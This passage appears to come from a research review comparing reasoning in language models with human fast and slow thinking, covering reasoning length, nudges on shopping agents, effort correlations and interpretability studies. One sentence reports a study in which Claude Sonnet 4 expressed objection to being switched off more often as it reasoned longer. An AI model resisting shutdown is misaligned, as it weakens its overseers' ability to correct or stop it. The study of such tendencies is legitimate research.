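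These failures are much weaker evidence for structural transfer. More thinking helped with contradictions and hurt with faces, but a single process that runs for longer could produce both results, depending on whether the evidence it gathers points to the right answer. In the example of the bag of coloured balls, if the right answer is red but only 40 per cent of the balls are red, one draw gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time. The majority of 25 draws gives it only about 15 per cent of the time. In the vehicle task, the simple rule may have misled GPT-4o in the same way.

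### When longer reasoning goes wrong

Gema and colleagues found similar failures on tasks that did not come from human psychology. In the simplest task, the model had to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered directly, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned for longer. In its chains of thought, it sometimes reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

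The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they gave the model a reasoning budget. In the second, they let it choose its own length, took five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter and longer reasoning. The second method is less reliable, because confusion may make a model both write more and answer wrongly. It produced some of the most dramatic results, including a fall in DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 70 to 30 per cent on the fruit question with five distractions. That fall did not appear when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning under both methods, so confusion alone probably does not explain its errors.

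In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, correlating with grades at 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 answered at once, it sensibly relied mainly on study hours. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors. Giving it 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

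These results don't show that reflection hurts AI in general. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests however long the models reasoned, and o3 improved with more reasoning on a version of the counting task that used computer code as the distraction. The models' errors also differed, with Claude models tending to pursue irrelevant details and OpenAI's tending to misjudge a question because it looked familiar. If the models shared a single human-like pattern of errors, their failures should have been more alike.

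Later work has found similarly mixed results. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that accuracy often rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant but hurt on some physics questions, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) associates long deliberation with failure on questions about what other people believe or want, and reports that limiting it helped. Models also often started from the answer options and looked for a justification instead of working out the answer first.

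Longer reasoning can also change what a model says about itself. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it minded being switched off, the share of answers expressing no objection fell from 60 to 47 per cent as it reasoned longer. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent, and answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. This is a minor concern for Herd's proposal, which relies on deliberation to keep agents to their intended goals.

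### Reasoning and outside influence

The study of nudges tested whether reasoning makes AI agents harder to influence. A nudge is a small change in how a choice looks that steers people without removing any options. In the study, 3,600 agents built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shopped for groceries on a simulated website. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, making 21,600 choices in all. Some agents found one product already selected, and others saw one labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half the agents had reasoning switched off, and half had it set to high effort.

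The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product about half the time. Agents kept the preselected product 92 per cent of the time without reasoning and 86 per cent with it. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96 per cent of the time without reasoning and 98 per cent with it. The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84 to 48 per cent, while GPT-5.4-mini's choice of labelled products rose from 91 to 99 per cent.

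The researchers had predicted these opposite effects from dual-process theory. They reasoned that a preselected option works on people who do not stop to think, while information about other customers works only on people who consider it. In the human experiment they adapted, people who liked to reflect were less susceptible to preselection, but the relationship was weak and inconsistent. The agents followed both kinds of nudge more than people did.

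This is decent evidence of behavioural transfer, but a simpler explanation also fits. Customer satisfaction is relevant to quality and preselection is not, so a shopper with little else to go on should consider satisfaction and ignore preselection. A single process that takes better account of relevant information would therefore produce both effects. Following the label is also not clearly an error. The researchers limit the comparison to behaviour and do not attribute two cognitive systems to the agents.

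### People and models on the same tasks

Someone can fail a task because they gathered poor evidence or because they drew the wrong conclusion from it, and accuracy alone may not show which. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) separates the two with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in each round, and then says which button is biased.

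To draw the best conclusion, a player can start by giving every button a score of 1. Each red result multiplies a button's score by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green one multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Suppose A has shown two reds, B has shown three reds and a green, and the player hasn't tried C or D:

A: 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24
B: 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 ≈ 1.17
C and D: 1 each

Dividing by the total, about 6.41, gives A a 51 per cent chance of being the biased button and B 18 per cent, although B has shown more reds.

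To measure the quality of inference, the researchers compared each player's final answer with the best answer from the same evidence. They then compared the evidence each player had gathered with what a specially trained program would have gathered. The data came from 46 people, who played 100 games each, and from language models, which played more than 55,000 games in total.

People found the biased button in about 61 per cent of games, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' inference, with some matching or beating people, but only modestly improved how they gathered evidence. The best models chose which buttons to press nearly as well as most participants, but the top quarter of people were clearly better.

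To describe how players combined evidence, the researchers fitted a running score for each button:

new score = (1 − β) × old score + latest evidence

The player weighs all the evidence equally when β is zero. A positive β gives earlier results less weight, and a negative one gives them more. In one game, the evidence favoured button C at first and button A later. The fitted score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stayed with C at low reasoning effort but moved to A at high effort. Reasoning usually brought β closer to zero and made final choices follow the evidence more consistently.

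Reasoning thus made the models more human-like, but largely by making them better, much as two students who both get full marks in arithmetic will give the same answers whatever methods they use. The researchers could also describe both low and high effort with one model by changing the values of the same few parameters. As in Forst and Glöckner's experiment on people, quick and careful choices did not require two separate mechanisms.

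Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found that similarities in meaning interfered with the answers of both people and language models on a new word-analogy task. In people, the interference also prompted step-by-step reasoning. Such a shared difficulty could give both people and models a reason to work in steps, but it is still unclear whether they do so by the same means.

*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* looked more directly for human-like structure and did not find it. The study built networks of words for people and for two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One layer represented System 1 and linked words by free association, such as "doctor" and "hospital". Two other layers represented System 2, one linking words through dictionary definitions and the other through categories, such as "doctor" and "cardiologist".

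Merging any two of the three human layers lost information about how the words were connected, but in both language models, the association and category layers could be merged with little loss. The researchers then measured gender bias by checking, for instance, whether "nurse" lay closer to "woman" than to "man" in each network. Among the human layers, bias was strongest in the association layer. The models had no consistent pattern of this kind.

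But the comparison was uneven. Thousands of volunteers supplied the human associations, while the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database. The models had to generate all three layers themselves. A model asked for the opposite of "chair" might answer "table", which is an association, not an opposite. Volunteers might have given the same answer, but a database can leave the entry blank. The result is therefore not strong evidence against structural transfer. A fair test would ask ordinary people for definitions and categories too.

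### Errors that models learned from people

GPT-3's high rate of tempting errors may come from patterns in the human text it learned from, rather than from a quick process that resembles human intuition. In that text, halving a number may have been the usual response to the word "half". The errors support behavioural transfer in either case, but they support structural transfer only if the model makes them for the same reason people do.

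The same difficulty affects the study of nudges. The researchers note that agents show the human pattern without the limits on effort and attention that usually explain it in people, and they suggest that the pattern may extend to any system trained to follow instructions and human preferences. But all six models also learned from human writing, which is full of people accepting defaults and trusting popular products, so their agreement is weak evidence about a system trained on different data. The researchers list training data among the possible causes.

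Copying is a less convincing explanation for some of the failures that Liu and colleagues found. People rarely write down how describing a face made them worse at recognising it, so a model could hardly have learned the effect by imitation. A limit of language that affects both people and models explains it better, because words leave out much of what distinguishes one face from another. The vehicle task is less clear, because human explanations contain many simple rules and a model trained on them may have learned to look for one.

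If language causes the face effect, the effect should depend on reasoning in words. A future system that deliberated with images or its own internal states might think about a face at length without getting worse at recognising it.

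## Experiments on effort, comparing reasoning length with human response time

Psychologists estimate how much effort a problem takes from how long people spend on it. Timing a language model would mostly measure the speed of the computer running it, so researchers count the tokens in its chain of thought instead. They give people and a reasoning model the same problems, then check whether the problems that take people longest also produce the longest chains.

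Researchers usually compare human response times with a model's token counts by calculating a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. They normally take logarithms first, so that a rise from 5 seconds to 10 counts the same as a rise from 50 to 100.

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared people with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on seven kinds of problem. Six were arithmetic in figures and in words, two kinds of formal logic, reasoning about relations, and common-sense judgements. The seventh, ARC, shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new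 grid.

Within a task, human times and R1's token counts correlated at 0.57 on average. The averages for the seven tasks correlated at 0.97, according to a follow-up study, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which extends the comparison to dilemmas in content moderation, reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 for the separate tasks. Both people and models spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on ARC. Fedorenko told MIT News, in *The cost of thinking*, that the agreement was striking because developers want correct answers and don't care whether a model reaches them as people do.

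The correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence because it rests on seven points, and the tasks differ in many ways at once, including how much there is to take in. A page of coloured grids gives both people and models more to work through than a two-number sum. The correlation of 0.57 is more informative because it comes from comparing problems of the same kind, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation in human times unexplained (0.57² is 0.32).

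### Removing the effect of length

Longer items take longer to read, and they may also give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that item length alone correlated with human response time at 0.67. Arthur therefore removed the effect of length before comparing people with models.

The experiment tested abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants chose between two explanations: that Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or that Alec's phone rang during a performance, which is the better answer. Arthur chose this task because a model might learn which forms of logical argument are hard and write more about them without reasoning more, whereas the wording of these stories doesn't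 show how hard each item is.

After Arthur removed the effect of length, the token counts of seven reasoning models still correlated with the response times of 120 people. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. But DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model told to think step by step, reached 0.20. The reasoning model R1 reached 0.33, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

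These figures may understate the match because a single chain of thought is a noisy measure. When Arthur averaged the token counts from 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B with some randomness, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

People and models also failed on similar items. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on items that R1 got right, and 47.8 per cent on items that it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the stories and had not memorised the answers. But people split almost evenly on the items that R1 got wrong, so some of the official answers may be debatable.

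### Three objections and the replies

In 2026, PNAS published three letters criticising de Varda and colleagues' experiment, each with a reply. Hu and Wang summarise these exchanges. Ivan Vankov and colleagues varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also noted that the model wrote at length about 2 + 2. If extra thinking doesn't improve the answers, they argued, the length of a reasoning chain may be a stylistic habit learned in training. De Varda and colleagues replied that length is linked to accuracy and increases with the known sources of difficulty in a problem.

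Vankov and colleagues' result is hard to interpret because several of these tasks are easy for reasoning models. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that R1 solved every problem in numerical arithmetic, syllogisms and formal logic. If GPT-OSS-120B does nearly as well, more effort can improve its accuracy only slightly. However, extra effort has also brought little benefit on other tasks. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that higher effort settings often add thinking tokens but bring only small gains in accuracy. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, more effort made no significant difference on two of the easier tests of reasoning about other people's minds.

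Y. Hu objected that the written reasoning might steer the later tokens without recording how the model solved the problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that it doesn't have to be an accurate record, because people's response times are informative even though their spoken accounts of their own thinking are unreliable. De Varda had already told MIT News that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in words.

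That reply is reasonable, but it makes the token count harder to justify as a measure of effort. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of mathematical problems in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in a reasoning chain had minimal influence on the answer. Such steps would only weaken the correlation with human times if they were spread at random. But a model may write more of them on hard problems, perhaps by repeating its doubts, and that alone would create a correlation.

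Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, and compared reasoning models and people to a car and a bird. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this, but answered that the agreement between reasoning length and human response time is still worth explaining. They said it concerns how much effort suits a problem, not the steps used to solve it. On that reading, the experiment supports behavioural transfer but isn't evidence for structural transfer.

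### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the agreement between reasoning length and human response time depends on the effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC. Every correlation within a task was positive, from 0.24 to 0.91, and the averages hardly changed with the setting. Across the six tasks, the correlation was about 0.89 at all three levels.

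The effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the reasoning chains were about as long at high effort as at low effort, and on the other tasks the differences were small compared with those between tasks. Hu and Wang warn in their methods section that a stable correlation would be uninformative if this happened. They nevertheless conclude that a model learns in training how much to write about each problem, and that the setting acts as an upper limit. This may be true of the GPT-OSS models, but the experiment can't show that the correlation with human response time would hold if effort changed substantially.

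The statistics are also inconclusive. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and Hu and Wang obtained factors of 0.41 to 0.43. The data were therefore about 2.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference as if it made one. By the usual convention, the ratio must exceed 3 to count as moderate evidence.

Other models would allow a better test. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) estimates that, for an agent built on GPT-5, going from minimal to low effort raised the cost of reasoning nearly 30-fold, and going to medium raised it about 100-fold.

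Hu and Wang's more useful results come from arithmetic, where they compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit ones. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, but these are effectively 16 comparisons repeated three times, because the setting made little difference. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in figures but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning length showed the same difference. A general habit of writing at length would not produce such a detailed match. However, carrying adds a step to any digit-by-digit calculation, so the match doesn't require a human kind of deliberation.

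### Models that copy another model's reasoning

Distillation changed the distribution of effort much more than the setting did. Hu and colleagues studied six smaller models trained to reproduce R1's chains of thought as well as its answers. They compared them with R1, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of the same six models without this training.

| Models | Mean correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 |
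| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six models before distillation | 0.53 |
| The same six after distillation | 0.34 |

The student models' average accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.0 per cent, while their effort became less human-like. A model can therefore get better at reasoning without reasoning longest on the problems that take people longest.

Hu and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to inflation, estimating that distillation multiplied the length of a model's output by about 2.44 regardless of the problem's difficulty. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the length of every chain by the same number would leave the correlation unchanged. The estimate comes from each model's average number of tokens per correct answer, which doesn't show how the increase varied between problems. The distilled models must also have spread the extra text unevenly, in a way that matched neither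 people nor R1.

They also conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning, because the student models learned by imitation and R1 learned by trial and error. This overstates the role of reinforcement learning. The ordinary models already reached 0.53 and 0.56 when told to think step by step, so R1's training added only a little to the existing agreement. The comparison also uses only one teacher model.

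### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

A correlation across problems shows whether people and models spend longer on the same ones, but not whether they stop for the same reasons. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed data on three of de Varda and colleagues' seven tasks, including the ARC puzzles (H-ARC below). Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which removes most of the effect of difficulty.

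| Task | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (H-ARC) | successes about 27% longer | failures about 26% longer |
| Common-sense inference (INTUIT) | successes about 11% longer, possibly by chance | failures about 39% longer |
| Relational reasoning (Cortes) | successes about 52% longer | successes about 36% longer |

On the visual puzzles, people spent less time on failed attempts than on successful ones, whereas the models produced longer reasoning when they failed. Puzzles that took people longer still tended somewhat to produce longer reasoning from the models, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. The models' failed reasoning chains also contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful chains of similar length.

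Many of the people seem to have given up early, but some worked hard and still got the wrong answer. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79.

The common-sense task shows the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker because the difference among people could be due to chance. On relational reasoning, the result depends on whether people and models are analysed separately, as in the table, or together. When Wang analysed them together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' reasoning was longer when they failed than when they succeeded. Both results are weak evidence because each model made only five to eight errors on this task.

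The visual puzzles provide the best evidence, but each model tried each puzzle only once. Wang therefore had to compare models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't, instead of comparing one model's good and bad attempts at the same puzzle. Successes were also rare. QwQ-32B, for example, failed 380 of 400 puzzles.

Wang's explanation, like Griffiths's formula for metareasoning, holds that another step is worth taking only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort. A person who sees no way forward may decide that the puzzle isn't worth more time. A model may keep writing because it has learned to expect that more text will help, or because its training rewarded long answers for their own sake. Wang proposes testing whether the extra text helps by randomly assigning the same model different token limits and measuring how often it succeeds. If accuracy levels off while the chains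 keep growing, the extra text is wasted.

### Less thinking on the hardest puzzles

Reasoning models also sometimes appear to give up. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested them on puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves and 8 need 255.

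On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on the largest. The reasoning models wrote more as the towers grew to about seven or eight discs, then wrote less on taller ones, though they had tokens left.

*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (Gorelik, 2025) compares this drop to human disengagement. In a 1966 experiment by Kahneman and Jackson Beatty, people's pupils widened as they held more digits in memory, up to about six or seven, and narrowed when the list grew longer. Gorelik argues that both people and models sensibly withdraw effort from a hopeless task, and suggests that "rest" periods might restore a model's performance as they do a person's.

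Two curves that rise and then fall are weak evidence for a shared process, especially when one shows pupil size during a memory test and the other shows the amount of text. The suggestion about rest is also implausible for a standard language model, which does not get tired and starts each new conversation in the same state. Han-yu Wang's results are evidence against models giving up as people do, because failed attempts at the visual puzzles were not shorter than successful ones. Gorelik compared puzzles of different sizes, so both patterns could occur, but comparing attempts at the same problem tests giving up more directly.

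There is also a dispute over how much of the collapse came from the test itself. According to Gorelik, Lawsen blamed many of the failures on unsolvable puzzles and limits on answer length. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) explains the length argument, assuming five tokens per move. Writing out the solution for eight discs once takes only about 1,300 tokens. But if a model has to rewrite the full sequence at every step, the total grows with the square of the number of moves. Six discs then need about 20,000 tokens and seven about 81,000, which is over the limit of 64,000.

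The same paper notes that 30,000 tokens would have been enough for the answers that Apple's researchers recorded on towers of up to eight discs. The limit therefore did not cut most of those answers short, although a model might have learned to avoid very long ones. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments with corrected puzzles and found that design flaws explained some of the failures, but that models still struggled as the puzzles grew.

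Later results suggest that reasoning models do not generally write less on hard problems. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several mental skills, the number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model and did not drop on the hardest tasks. However, all of these tasks may be easier for models than Apple's largest puzzles, so a drop could still occur at greater difficulty. Researchers still use puzzles of adjustable size to look for the point where performance collapses, as in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). The broader claim in Apple's title is hard to defend, given that language models have since proved theorems. A model that makes a mistake in a list of 255 moves may be able to reason but be bad at long, repetitive execution.

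### Token counts in an association test

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test by using token counts in place of reaction times. In the human version, people sort words with two keys, for example pressing one for men's names and career words and the other for women's names and family words. The pairings then switch. People are usually slower when a pairing goes against a stereotype, which psychologists interpret as a sign of automatic associations.

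Lee and Lai told three models which pairing to follow, then gave them one word to sort, such as "Steve". They ran ten such tests, with 12,920 prompts per model. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote significantly more for the less familiar pairing in nine tests, and DeepSeek R1 did so in eight. The differences were often a few dozen tokens.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern for flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people. But on all six tests of race and gender, it used more tokens for the stereotyped pairing. For example, it used about 67 more tokens to link men with career and women with family than to do the reverse. Lee and Lai suggest that safety training made the model reason at greater length about sensitive requests. The model refused 21 per cent of all prompts, and nearly all the refusals were in the tests on race, so its results on those tests are based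 on an incomplete set of answers.

The reversal is a reason for caution about the whole method, because it suggests that token counts can reflect a developer's training choices as well as the difficulty of a task. Sorting "Steve" under "career" is no harder than sorting it under "family", yet Claude wrote more when the answer was "career", apparently because of what that answer implied. Token counts are also an odd substitute for reaction times in this particular test, which relies on people answering too fast to deliberate, because a chain of thought is the part of a model's work that most resembles deliberation.

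### How one process could produce the agreement

Almost all of the agreement between people and models in these experiments is about which problems are hard, and a single process can take longer on harder problems. Suppose someone draws red and blue balls from a bag, putting each one back, and stops once one colour has come up three more times than the other. This takes 3.7 draws on average if 90 per cent of the balls are red, and 8.1 if only 60 per cent are. A computer following the same rule would also need more draws for the second bag. Over many bags, its averages would match the person's almost perfectly, although neither has a special process for difficult bags.

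The rule in this example is too simple to explain Han-yu Wang's results, because for any one bag, wrong answers take as many draws on average as right ones. Small additions would fix that. If people sometimes lose patience and guess after a draw or two, their wrong answers will tend to be quick. If some attempts start with misleading evidence, they will tend to be both slow and wrong, like the models' failures on the visual puzzles. People and models could therefore differ in when they stop without either having two kinds of thinking. A test for two kinds would need to find a dissociation that no single process could produce, rather than a correlation between response times and token counts.

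The agreement is evidence against the strongest form of the non-transfer argument, on which human difficulty would tell us nothing about AI. It is less useful for choosing between the default-extension argument, which predicts that AI thinks longest about what people find hard, and the convergence claim, which predicts that it thinks longest where thinking helps. The two predictions coincide on most of the problems researchers have used, because problems with more steps take both people and AI longer. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that the length of a model's reasoning depended on how many steps it had to track, not on how many states the problem allowed.

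Models also do not always use more tokens where they would help. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes an experiment that fits neither prediction: R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when squaring a number than when adding and then squaring, although it was less accurate on the two-step task.

The two predictions would be easier to tell apart on problems that people find hard only because they have to remember a lot. A model can look back at the text, so it should need little extra reasoning for these problems. If it still wrote long chains of reasoning, their length would more likely come from habits learned from human writing than from the demands of the problem.

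## Studies of what happens inside the models

A model can make the kinds of errors people make, and reason longest about problems people find hard, even if it uses the same mechanism for quick and considered answers. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* points out that much of the evidence for the division in humans also describes differences in performance, speed and control without explaining the mechanism behind them. In a language model, researchers can trace at least part of the mechanism.

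### One network, run many times

A reasoning model uses the same network, with the same weights, for every token in its chain of thought. If it writes 2,000 tokens before it answers, it has made 2,000 forward passes through that network. Turning thinking off doesn't change the network either. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains that the software puts an empty thinking section after the question, and the model goes straight to its answer.

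One theory of human thinking holds that Type 2 thinking chains automatic Type 1 steps together through working memory. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026) attributes hierarchical theories of this kind to the philosophers Peter Carruthers and Keith Frankish. Each forward pass of a model resembles one of these automatic steps.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses language models to describe human thinking, treating fast thinking as a short chain of thought and slow thinking as a long one. In this account, people answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem because it is a highly probable pattern that comes out when the chain is short, and a memory load is a second process that keeps competing with the first. The theory shows how one mechanism could produce both kinds of thinking, but it assumes the difference between them from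 the start, so it is not evidence that people think this way.

A model that uses the same network for quick and long answers could still have more than one kind of processing. One set of parts in the network could matter for quick answers and another for long ones, just as one computer can run programs as different as a chess program and a spreadsheet.

### Adding 36 and 59 in a single pass

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what can happen within one forward pass. The company's researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity each corresponding to a concept, and traced how the features affected one another and the answer.

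When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any working, two pathways work in parallel. One estimates the sum at near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If "near 92" means roughly 88 to 97, the only number that fits both results is 95.

When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. Similarly, Roitman notes that people are often unaware that intuition has already narrowed down the evidence they are deliberating about.

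The two pathways are separate mechanisms, and one is less precise than the other, but they are not a fast system and a slow one, because they run at the same time and neither is a backup for the other. The boundary between fast and slow thinking also differs from the human one in this example, since most adults need working memory to carry the 1, while the model needs only one pass.

Other researchers have found different methods of addition, also unlike the one schools teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models represent numbers as points on spirals and add by manipulating the spirals, a procedure called the Clock algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers.

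A single pass can also contain steps that depend on each other. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activates features for Texas and then connects them to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It selected "rabbit" before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit".

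A forward pass is only roughly comparable to one automatic step, because a single pass may include a short chain of inference and some planning. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Understanding the results for a few dozen words takes several hours, so the method can't yet trace a chain of thought thousands of words long.

### What reasoning training adds

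If extended answers needed their own mechanisms, training a model to reason should create them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by comparing nine reasoning models with their base models, the versions from before reasoning training.

The researchers first trained a small network to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into between 5 and 15 categories, based on the model's internal activity. Typical operations in such chains are checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. For each category, the researchers then found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made the base model perform the same operation when they added it.

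The researchers next built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. When both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid used it. When their predictions differed, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to determine which category applied, then steered the base model toward that category. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed. The table shows results for two reasoning models, both built from the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

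| Reasoning training | Maths test | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three maths tests, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, and about 11 per cent for the others, which had learned at least partly by copying example reasoning. For the reinforcement-learning models, the researchers had to push only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. When they chose categories at random, the hybrids closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap in the two models tested. When they pushed in random directions, the base model did worse than it had before.

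Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation changes the abilities themselves. On this account, reinforcement learning adds metareasoning rather than a second reasoning system. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) offers some evidence that reasoning training is selective. In models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, it consistently strengthened three behaviours and left others largely unchanged.

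The conclusion is reasonable, though "when" understates the help the base model gets. The hybrid has to run the full reasoning model at every step to find where the base model is about to diverge from it, which is much more help than a reminder to check one's work. The two largest reinforcement-learning models also recovered only about half to 60 per cent of the gap on the harder tests, so their training may have added something that the categories don't capture. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distillation may partly reflect their difficulty in finding the right directions.

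The base models had learned from human text, so the experiment does little for the convergence claim.

### A spectrum, or a mixture of two styles

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer either System 1 or System 2 answers. They prepared 2,000 questions, each with a System 1 answer and a System 2 answer, based on ten well-known mental shortcuts. One question was whether a fasting diet is effective. The System 1 answer pointed to celebrities who follow the diet and look healthy, and the System 2 answer said that it depends on the scientific evidence and the person's health.

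Llama originally scored 90.7 per cent on SingleEq, a set of arithmetic word problems. Its System 2 version scored 94.4 per cent, and its System 1 version scored 77.2 per cent. The System 1 versions did better than the System 2 versions on common-sense questions, mainly because System 2 training tended to lower those scores. System 1 training improved Llama's common-sense scores by less than 1.5 points.

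The researchers then trained seven models on mixtures of the two kinds of answer, from one-eighth System 2 to seven-eighths. Accuracy changed smoothly as the share of System 2 answers increased. The researchers describe this as a spectrum, which would fit Magda Osman's theory that people have a single system whose representations vary continuously.

But a model that switches between two separate mechanisms could produce the same smooth change. Suppose it answers each SingleEq problem in one of two ways, one with 77.2 per cent accuracy and the other with 94.4. If it uses the more accurate way on an eighth of the problems, it will score about 79 per cent. If it uses it on half, it will score about 86, and on seven-eighths, about 92. The average rises steadily although no answer is between the two styles. To tell a spectrum from a mixture, researchers would have to check whether individual answers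 are intermediate.

The training also had little to do with speed. The researchers had matched the lengths of the two kinds of answer, at about 82 and 84 tokens, so that models would not simply learn to prefer longer ones. The models mostly learned a style of argument, confident in one case and hedged in the other. However, the System 2 versions wrote longer answers in testing, so learning the style may have led them to do some extra reasoning.

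### A shorter chain or an earlier stop

An effort setting changes the amount of reasoning, but when the chain is shorter, the model may be reasoning differently from the start, or it may be reasoning in the same way and stopping sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba separated these possibilities in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (August 2026) by comparing answers after the same number of tokens. If a low-effort run finished after 300 tokens, they cut the high-effort run on the same question at 300 and made the model answer from what it had written.

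One study tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. When the low-effort runs finished, their answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those from the high-effort runs, which were still unfinished. A finished run has reached an answer while an unfinished one may still be exploring, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that low effort produces more efficient reasoning.

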